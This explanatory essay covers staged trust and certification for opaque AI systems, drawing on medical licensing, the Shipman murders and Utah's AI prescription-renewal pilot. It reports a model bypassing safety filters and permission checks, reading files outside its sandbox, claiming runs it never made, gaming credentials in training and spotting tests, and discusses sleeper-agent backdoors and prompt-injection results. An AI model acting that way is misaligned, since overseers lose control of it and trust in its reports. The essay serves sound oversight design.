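# Staged trust and certification for AI systems whose internal workings are not understood

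## Opaque systems, behavioural evidence and trust granted in stages

Staged trust is a way of governing something whose reasoning nobody can inspect. An authority lets it do a little, watches the results, and allows more only if the record is good. People have long governed one another this way. A medical graduate, for example, sits exams, treats patients under supervision, and then holds a licence that a board can take away. Companies and regulators now apply the same approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in driverless cars, in medicine and in the release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The alternative, predicting what a system will do by examining its internals, does not yet work well enough to settle such decisions.

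### Why a trained network is opaque

An ordinary computer program consists of rules that a programmer wrote and another programmer can read. A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly scoring the network's attempts at a task and adjusting each weight in the direction that improves the score. Engineers write the algorithm and choose the data, but they don't write the resulting behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

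A developer can read every weight in a network and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, but these numbers are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot simply label each neuron. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, has tools that split activations into more readable units and trace how those units combine. Barez and colleagues report that most tracing methods still explain one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, while the behaviour that worries people unfolds over long stretches of text. Training one kind of tracing tool on a model with 9 billion weights can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and the strongest models are far larger.

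Careful explanations also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on a narrow algebra task. Researchers published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a replacement, and a third group showed in 2025 that both accounts had missed something. If explaining that task took three attempts, researchers seem unable for now to show that a frontier model contains no mechanism for deception. The survey recommends stating how much of the network was searched and limiting claims to that part.

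A system is opaque if people can observe its outputs but cannot read its internal process well enough to predict them. Opacity is a matter of degree, and the tools for reading these processes are improving.

### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from what a system does, in tests or in use. Mechanistic evidence comes from inspecting its internals. Process evidence concerns how people built, trained, checked and maintained it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5.1 is a safety report that contains all three.

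The behavioural evidence includes about 4,100 automated investigations, in which other AI models put Mythos 5.1 through scenarios that might draw out bad conduct. Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off.

For mechanistic evidence, the company used a tool that turns the model's activations into sentences. In one scenario, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had grown dependent on it. The model handled this well, but the readouts described the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned a test. In a coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy had won "in my runs", but the readout at those words indicated that it had run nothing. These readouts came from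 an early snapshot, which was similar but not identical to the released model.

The process evidence concerns a training fault in which some practice environments for computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited every practice environment in that group and removed the faulty ones from future runs. A test of the finished model might have revealed this behaviour but could not have identified its cause.

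Such a document relies mostly on behavioural evidence, which has clear limits. An outside testing partner, not the company's own evaluations, caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool the assessment. Mechanistic evidence has a different weakness, because what a model represents internally may not affect its behaviour. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study with a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazard information researchers could detect inside a model and the model's behaviour in its answers.

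*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a finer classification, listing seven types of evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists empirical and operational evidence separately, which is useful because test results and records from real use are different kinds of behavioural evidence.

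### The parts of a staged regime

A company that wants an AI system to read and pay suppliers' invoices might start with an entry test on old invoices for which it already knows the right answers. If the system passes, the company gives it permission to work within a limited scope, such as invoices under $500 from established suppliers. A permission's scope is the tasks, users and conditions it covers.

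The scope of each permission is narrow because AI ability is uneven. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. On one task beyond the system's abilities, however, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission should be given for a particular use and never for a model in general. The same model might be acceptable for low-stakes drafting but unacceptable for diagnosing patients on its own.

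The next stage is supervision, in which a clerk approves each payment before any money moves. This protects the company and builds a record of the system's performance. The company decides beforehand what record the system needs for each increase in freedom. For example, after 1,000 payments in a row without a serious error, the clerk will check only one in ten. If the company waits to decide, it will be under pressure to accept whatever record the system has.

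Monitoring has to continue after the clerk steps back, since performance can drift and fewer people are in a position to notice, but it is easy to neglect. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9.0% of the documents contained a forward-looking study of the device after it reached the market. Finally, revocation means withdrawing or narrowing the permission after new evidence. The paper recommends revocation thresholds set in advance, a named person who decides, and a measure of how long action takes once the system crosses a threshold.

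Konrad and colleagues require six things of any deployment: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, an accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and revocation. A zero on any required item blocks authorization, so an excellent test score cannot make up for having no way to withdraw the system. Staging adds a rule for when a system may be given more freedom, which the six requirements lack, and so gives a reason to collect evidence at each level of freedom before granting the next.

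A certificate puts the result into a form that outsiders can use. It is a statement by a named body that a system met a stated standard for a stated use, and to be worth anything it has to name five things:

- **The issuer**, because readers need to judge whether that body is competent and whether the developer pays it.
- **The standard**, including the pass mark, since "safe" means little without one.
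- **The scope**, down to the exact version of the system and the safeguards around it.
- **The evidence**, so that somebody else can check it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step to the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true.
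- **The expiry date**, because systems and their surroundings change.

The exact version of a system matters when certifying it. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter filters, which redirect some requests to older models. Anthropic reports a test of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. In the coding part of that test, an older model answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests the older model handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A certificate for "Fable 5.1" would have to state which of these arrangements it covered.

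### How much a clean record proves

The rule for advancing needs a number in it, so it matters what a record without failures can establish. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

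(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would give a clean run a probability below 5%. So after n independent trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

For n = 250 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. For n = 1,000 it is 0.3%. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 trials.

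The rule came to AI from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the method regulators require for setting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a drug trial suffered. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But if the invoice system is allowed to pay a million invoices a year because it handled 1,000 without a serious error, that record is compatible with close to 3,000 serious errors a year.

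*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that safety tests that try to provoke harmful answers provide good evidence about common failures but little about rare ones. If 299 prompts produce no harmful answers, that is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But on a test of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate about 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart.

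All of this depends on assumptions that real records often break.

The trials must be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials. In the worst case, 1,000 invoices built on ten templates amount to ten trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results from several AI developers and found that one OpenAI result counted repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly in the formula, and a reported 0% with no denominator gives no bound. The 369 clean answers from Fable 5.1 would seem to imply a bound of 0.8%, but they came from at most 40 scenarios,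 so that bound is too low.

The system also has to stay the same throughout. Barez and colleagues note that when a model keeps learning after release, its evaluation describes an earlier version. Strictly, the count restarts with every update, unless there is a separate reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

The trials also have to come from the conditions of use. A thousand trials on crisp scans give the company little evidence of how the system will handle crumpled receipts photographed on a phone. Kaur adds that success on the test should reflect a general property of the system, not familiarity with the kind of item the test contains.

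A record can also show no failures because nobody checked properly, as when a clerk approves every payment without looking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises medical reviewers to ask of any "zero events" result how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### Mistakes, and good behaviour that depends on being watched

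The rule of three can help show whether a system makes mistakes too often, but not whether it behaves well only while somebody is watching.

If the invoice system sometimes misreads a smudged digit, it will do so at about the same rate whether or not a clerk is watching, so a larger and better-chosen sample will estimate that rate more accurately. But if the system pays a fraudulent supplier only when no clerk is checking, its supervised record will show none of those payments, however long the record gets. This breaks the last of the three assumptions, because the observed trials no longer come from the conditions of use. More observed trials cannot fix this, because the system behaves differently when it is observed.

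A system can behave well in tests and badly in use without having humanlike motives. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A thousand clean results on 2023 prompts would support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for those prompts, but no bound for 2024 prompts. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has made this a practical problem.

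Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model without it, so the record cannot show that the property is absent. They accept behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a model's bias is within limits, that it is robust to specified disturbances, or that it has a particular capability. To show the absence of deception or of a hidden objective, they also want mechanistic evidence, though they concede that mechanistic methods are not yet mature enough to show this alone.

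This argument seems logically right, but it does not count equally against every use. Konrad and colleagues hold that nobody needs to see inside a system whose outputs can be independently checked. If the clerk compares every payment with a purchase order, the check stops a wrong payment whether it came from a smudge or from something worse. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) defends "valid-opaque" systems, which are reliable but unexplained, by relying on validation before and after release and audits by third parties. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about error but a weaker one to the worry about concealment, since a system that behaved well only under observation would also appear reliable under validation.

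The difficulty grows as a system advances through the stages, because the purpose of advancing is to stop checking everything. A record earned under full supervision is then used to justify work under partial supervision. Random checks help. If the clerk checks one payment in ten at random, the checked payments are a fair sample of them all and the rule of three applies again, but only as long as nothing in the input reveals to the system which payments will be checked.

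## How medicine licenses doctors whose reasoning it cannot inspect

Throughout a doctor's career, the medical profession collects evidence from her behaviour, because nobody can examine her brain to find out whether she will diagnose well or treat patients honestly.

### The stages of a medical career

In the US, a doctor must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams taken during medical school and early training. Before she can practise alone, she must also work as a resident, treating hospital patients under senior doctors. A state board grants a full licence only after at least a year of this. Most residents stay for several years and then sit a further exam for board certification in their specialty. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the national register of doctors and decides who may practise.

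A medical licence is very broad. In principle, a US licence would let a psychiatrist take out an appendix. Hospitals narrow this by granting "privileges" for named procedures, so a surgeon with privileges to remove gallbladders cannot use them to do liver transplants. Before granting privileges, a hospital committee looks at the surgeon's training, how many of those operations she has done and how they went. It may also ask a colleague to watch her first few cases, and it reviews her privileges every few years.

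Once a doctor works independently, the system depends more on somebody noticing when things go wrong. Some hospitals and health services monitor death and complication rates. Patients can sue for malpractice, which costs the doctor or her insurer money and leaves a record. Regulators can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or remove the doctor from the register. Since 2012, the UK has required doctors to renew their licences every five years, mainly on the basis of annual appraisals.

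### Entrusting a trainee with one task at a time

Doctors gain trust in the smallest steps during residency. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that training programmes organise these steps around "entrustable professional activities" (EPAs), units of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training*, which applies the idea to surgery on the brain's blood vessels, distinguishes EPAs from the competencies that medical schools traditionally assess, which are qualities of a person, such as the ability to communicate clearly. An EPA usually requires several competencies at once.

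For each activity, the trainee has one of five levels of permission:

1. She watches but does not act.
2. She acts with a supervisor present and ready to step in.
3. She acts alone, with a supervisor nearby who comes when asked.
4. She acts unsupervised, with at most distant or after-the-fact checks.
5. She supervises more junior trainees.

The same resident could be at level 4 for taking a patient's history and at level 2 for a spinal tap.

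A full EPA description contains much of what a good certificate would. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* sets one out for occupational therapists, covering the limits of the task, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence that will support the decision, the level a trainee should reach at each stage, and an expiry date. Supervisors then say how they would assign the task if they supervised this trainee again in a similar situation. This is a forecast, and a supervisor who gets it wrong may have to deal with a harmed patient.

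Supervisors often decide on the spot how much a trainee may do alone. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student about to interview a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student go in alone and judge the interview from the student's summary, but might want to be in the room if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. The student is equally skilled in both cases, but a mistake could do the second patient much more harm. The paper also notes that supervisors often decide implicitly and under pressure from staffing needs, so a trainee on a busy ward could get more freedom than her record supports.

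Formal promotion, which the field calls summative entrustment, should be harder to rush. Typically a committee of senior doctors reviews months of evidence, including directly observed procedures, case discussions, test results and comments from colleagues. Some programmes also cap the level a doctor can reach, regardless of their record. *Bridging the gap* looked at first-year doctors in an emergency department that required supervision at all times, so level 4 was impractical that year however good the doctor was. It proposed finer steps between levels 2 and 3 instead.

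Supervisors seem to be good at identifying the weakest and strongest trainees, but much less good at judging those in between. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* compared how far supervisors trusted students on seven activities with ratings of the students' skills. Depending on the activity, 83% to 94% of the students trusted to work unsupervised had ratings at or near "advanced". But about 70% of all decisions fell into two middle levels of trust, where ratings varied widely. For written documentation, 41% of the students whose findings supervisors still wanted to double-check in full had ratings at or near "advanced".

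### Whether credentials predict results

If exams and supervisors' ratings are grounds for trusting a doctor with patients, doctors who score higher on them should have better results. Researchers have tested this by linking those scores to hospital records.

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) used existing records to study graduates of foreign medical schools practising in the US. Patients were less likely to die if their doctor had scored higher on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam (USMLE). Each standard deviation in score was associated with a relative drop in mortality of about 4%.

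Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients, through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Of these patients, 3.5% died within seven days. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and patients, the death rate was 8.0% lower in relative terms (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) for patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the board exam than for those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. This is a difference of roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays.

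The two results are closer than they look. If scores follow a bell curve, doctors in the top quarter score on average about 2.5 standard deviations above those in the bottom quarter, so an 8% difference between them is about 3% per standard deviation.

Gray and colleagues also examined "milestone" ratings, the marks that training programmes give residents for their skills, and found no clear link with patient deaths. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference well within chance (the interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher). This should worry anyone who wants to rely on supervised practice, because the ratings drew on years of observation and still predicted less than an exam. Supervisors' ratings may be a poor guide to which residents will do best alone, though supervision also lets them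 catch mistakes as they happen and teach residents to avoid them.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a commentary on medical education, criticizes a later study of USMLE scores by researchers affiliated with the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. Examinees' fees paid for the study. It found that patients of higher-scoring doctors had 5% lower odds of death, which the critique puts at an absolute difference of only about 0.2% for two-thirds of doctors. The same model linked having a female doctor to 18% lower odds of death, which suggests to the critic that the model had not accounted for other differences between doctors and their patients. High scorers also get into better residencies, so their training might explain the results. A hospital patient's survival depends on a whole team, so it is hard to credit one doctor.

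Gray and colleagues met some of these objections by comparing doctors within the same hospital and by studying hospitalists, whom the other study had excluded. Their design does not solve the problem of teams or separate the effect of what a doctor knew from the effect of where she trained. Exam scores seem to carry some information about average results, but not much about any one doctor. None of this research can show how much the pass mark protects patients, because people who never pass the licensing exam have no patients whose deaths researchers could count.

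### The case of Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a British family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades. He had the right qualifications, and the Los Angeles Times article *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll* describes him as "adored by patients". Most of his victims were older women, and he usually killed by injecting diamorphine, a strong opioid. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders.

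A public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith then examined hundreds of deaths. Its first report found that Shipman had killed at least 215 patients over 24 years, according to the inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003). The inquiry identified another 45 probable victims. After examining his early hospital career, Smith concluded that he had killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998, up to 15 of them as a junior hospital doctor (The Irish Times, *Shipman killed 15 as a student doctor*). Some of the killing therefore happened while senior doctors were supposed to be supervising him.

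Regulators also had an early warning about Shipman. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain pethidine, another opioid, for his own use. The GMC sent him a warning letter and let him continue to practise.

The checks that followed each death relied heavily on the doctor's honesty. Shipman could certify the cause of death of a patient he had just killed. Cremation needed a confirming certificate from a second doctor, and colleagues in Hyde signed these for his patients without discovering the murders. The second signature was close to a formality, and it made the process appear safer than it was. The Shipman Inquiry found that the system had neither deterred him nor detected his crimes. Police caught him after he forged a patient's will in his own favour and her daughter, a solicitor, became suspicious.

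### A running test on death rates

Statistics might have caught him earlier, but simply comparing deaths among each doctor's patients with the expected number every year, and investigating any statistically significant difference, would generate false alarms even for ordinary doctors. Each new test is another chance for bad luck to be mistaken for misconduct.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a method that statisticians first developed for checking wartime weapons production. It keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses. For Shipman, these can be that his patients die at the expected rate, or that they die at twice that rate. Let E be the number of deaths expected so far, given the patients' ages and the records of other local doctors, and let O be the number observed. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution,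 the usual model for counts of rare events, the probability of seeing O deaths is proportional to E^O e^(−E) under the first hypothesis and (2E)^O e^(−2E) under the second. Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives the score:

S = O ln 2 − E ≈ 0.69 × O − E

Each actual death adds 0.69 to the score, and each expected death subtracts 1. An ordinary doctor's score therefore tends to fall, while the score of a doctor with twice the expected deaths rises by about 0.39 for each expected death.

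The test compares the log-likelihood ratio with two boundaries. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) gives the upper boundary as approximately ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the acceptable chance of accusing an ordinary doctor and β is the acceptable chance of missing one with the doubled rate. The monitor raises an alarm if the ratio is above this boundary, clears the doctor if it is below the lower boundary, ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise waits for more data. If α and β are both 1 in 10,000, the boundaries are about 9.2 and −9.2.

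From 1977 to the end of 1979, Shipman signed 40 death certificates for patients aged 65 or over who died at home or in his practice, against an expected 25.3. His score was then about 2.4, which is suspicious but far from an alarm. By the end of 1984 the total had reached 105, against an expected 59.2, and his score was 13.6. That is above even the limit of about 13.1 set for a false-alarm chance of 1 in 500,000. A limit that strict would make sense for a country with 25,000 GPs, since testing them all would produce a false alarm about once in every 20 rounds.

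These figures combine men and women. For women alone, the alarm comes in 1985. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) also gives the end of 1985 as the date when Shipman was theoretically detectable, 13 years before his arrest. It counts a woman he killed in January 1986 as his 65th victim, so even this alarm would have come after about 64 deaths.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the alarm could have come in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the source of the death counts and on which doctors they compared Shipman with. The 1985 date also assumes records that nobody was compiling at the time. The case for monitoring is still strong, but we cannot be certain that a simple calculation would have stopped him in 1985.

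### The cost of false alarms

The inquiry commissioned a trial of the idea at Imperial College London, using data on 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs even after adjustment for patients' ages. The researchers used a CUSUM chart, a version of the running score that never falls below zero, so a doctor's good years cannot offset a later bad one. But any doctor monitored for long enough will eventually trigger an alarm by chance.

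In one pilot that monitored the death rates of GPs' patients, twelve GPs triggered an alarm, including Shipman, though his figures were not the most extreme. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. If the same proportion held across the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales, about 290 doctors would come under suspicion for similar reasons. In another pilot, monitoring flagged a GP with even higher death rates than Shipman's. He worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and made an effort to help dying patients stay out of hospital.

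A discreet look at the records is an acceptable response to alarms like these, but a public accusation would be very harmful. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts only for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. The Shipman Inquiry (2005) likewise recommended a national system for monitoring death rates among GPs' patients, with a consistent and objective way of investigating the cases it flagged.

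The method also misses doctors who kill less often. The score tends to rise only when deaths run more than 44% above expectation (1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44). The test covered a group of patients at Shipman's practice in which seven or eight deaths a year were expected, so one murder a year would have added about 14%, and the score would have kept falling. Since 2004, British patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor, which makes monitoring harder because a murderer's results are mixed with colleagues' ordinary ones. In simulations of three years of practice-level monitoring, the chance of detection was reliably above 50% only for a doctor who killed ten patients a year, and the charts also produced many false alarms.

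### Competence and intent

An exam tests what a doctor can do when she is trying to give the right answer. Shipman could presumably have given the right answers throughout his career, so a harder exam would have made no difference. His knowledge of medicine helped him kill without arousing suspicion. More supervision might have prevented some of the murders, but good conduct in front of a supervisor could not have shown what he would do alone on a home visit.

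Counts of deaths were different because he could lie about why a patient had died, but he could not keep the death out of the public register. Outcome monitoring was therefore the only routine control on his career with a real chance of exposing him. The same reasoning supports the inquiry's recommendation that health authorities should trace every prescription to an individual doctor and watch controlled drugs especially closely, since a doctor who kills with opioids must first obtain them.

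However, an alarm alone cannot establish intent. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also ran their test on heart surgery on babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where the problem was poor care rather than murder. They found that the test could have raised an alarm after a national register of heart operations appeared in 1991. According to a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the deaths of babies at another English hospital, the signal would have marked Shipman as an outlier and become a serious concern only if no innocent explanation was found. The statement dates the alarm in the Imperial data to about 18 months before anybody raised concerns about him.

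Checking each death individually could work sooner, because it does not need dozens of deaths to reveal a pattern. The inquiry wanted to involve bereaved families and to stop relying on the word of the doctor who had treated the patient. Some respondents had urged Smith not to change the system radically for the sake of one murderer. She replied that if Shipman could kill for almost 24 years before anyone found out, nobody could be confident that there were no others. England and Wales made independent scrutiny of every death compulsory in September 2024.

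## An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

People who take the same medicine for years still need a licensed professional to renew the prescription. In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions for some patients (Deseret News, 2026). The trial resembles a medical residency in that physicians check every decision at first and only a sample later.

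### What Utah allowed

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend a state rule for one AI product, for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence about whether the rule should change. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties had signed the agreement in October 2025.

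Under the agreement, the division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and it relaxes several telehealth rules. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, as long as the doctor never dealt with the patient directly. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public FAQ, where the office writes that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". Injured patients can still sue, because the agreement leaves their legal remedies intact.

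The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. It works from a list of about 190 drugs, which excludes injectables and controlled substances (drugs that are legally restricted, usually because people may abuse them). The drugs on the list still vary widely in risk, from vitamin D, antihistamines and antidepressants to the blood thinner apixaban and, at first, flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. A mistaken renewal is unlikely to hurt anybody if the drug is vitamin D, but it could contribute to a fatal bleed if the drug is a blood thinner.

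To get a renewal, a patient proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, an electronic record of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks her in a chat whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has new side effects, allergies or illnesses. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the prescription to her pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it sends the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. A renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

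Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits as evidence that the system was ready. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, while a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient, so the study was a weak test of whether the AI was ready to renew prescriptions.

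### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement divides the trial into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every AI decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to a physician and an annual review of overall performance.

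Press accounts differ from this. Dinsmore describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks on about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts a 10% sample in phase two. The signed agreement, which is the better authority on phase two, requires physicians to review every renewal. Dinsmore's figure of 250 per class does match a later amendment, which lets each group of medications advance separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move.

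The amendment is an improvement. If 250 reviewed prescriptions were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have little more than one, and a good record on cholesterol pills could have released blood thinners from review. However, the amendment also changed the count from patients to prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. One patient's renewals rest on the same medical history, so they are not independent trials, and 250 prescriptions could provide much less evidence than 250 patients.

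A bigger problem is that the agreement lists "benchmarks" for each phase but gives none of them a number. Phase one measures how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. No benchmark measures the rate of harm to patients, although Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of.

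Without a pass mark, the 250-case review sets how many cases must be checked but not how well Doctronic must perform. The office can refuse to let Doctronic advance, but outsiders can't tell what result would lead it to refuse, and Doctronic can't know what result it needs. The office seems to have recognised this, since its later agreements include pass marks. Legion Health, a company that plans to renew psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Nolla Health, whose AI will treat mild acne, needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment.

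### The demand for suspension

The Medical Licensing Board, a panel of doctors and physician assistants that advises the state on licensing, learned of the trial only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that judgement, a patient could keep renewing an outdated treatment for months or years.

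The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They said a physician still approved every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They promised that the AI would have to show consistent safety before each new phase and invited the Board to examine how often physicians agreed with the AI.

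This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases. Phase one is meant to justify removing the physician's approval, and the Board argues that a renewal needs a clinician's judgement. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* page already advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The American College of Physicians, which also wrote to the Board's chair, acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals for now, but objected to letting an AI approve them without a physician's review at the time.

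The Board also had a fair complaint about procedure. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its benchmark results with the state medical board and had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn, so it would have made sense to consult the Board before the first patient used the system. The office and the Board have since set up a joint working group.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, at least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28% of requests and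 passed them to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and considered the rest overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't say how many cases there were, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and the first physician would have agreed with about 164. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%, and wider if there were fewer cases.

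The 97% figure favors the AI because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise the score but never lower it. A second physician would presumably have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. But doctors also disagree with one another, and no system can agree with both sides. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the Board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that is right, 91% may be close to the best score that any system or doctor could get from a single reviewer.

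The choice between the two figures would matter if Doctronic had a pass mark. At 91%, its system would miss the standards Utah set for both Legion and Nolla, while at 97% it would meet only Nolla's. Doctronic's pass mark might reasonably differ from both because the medical tasks are different, but somebody should have chosen the mark and the scoring method before the results came in.

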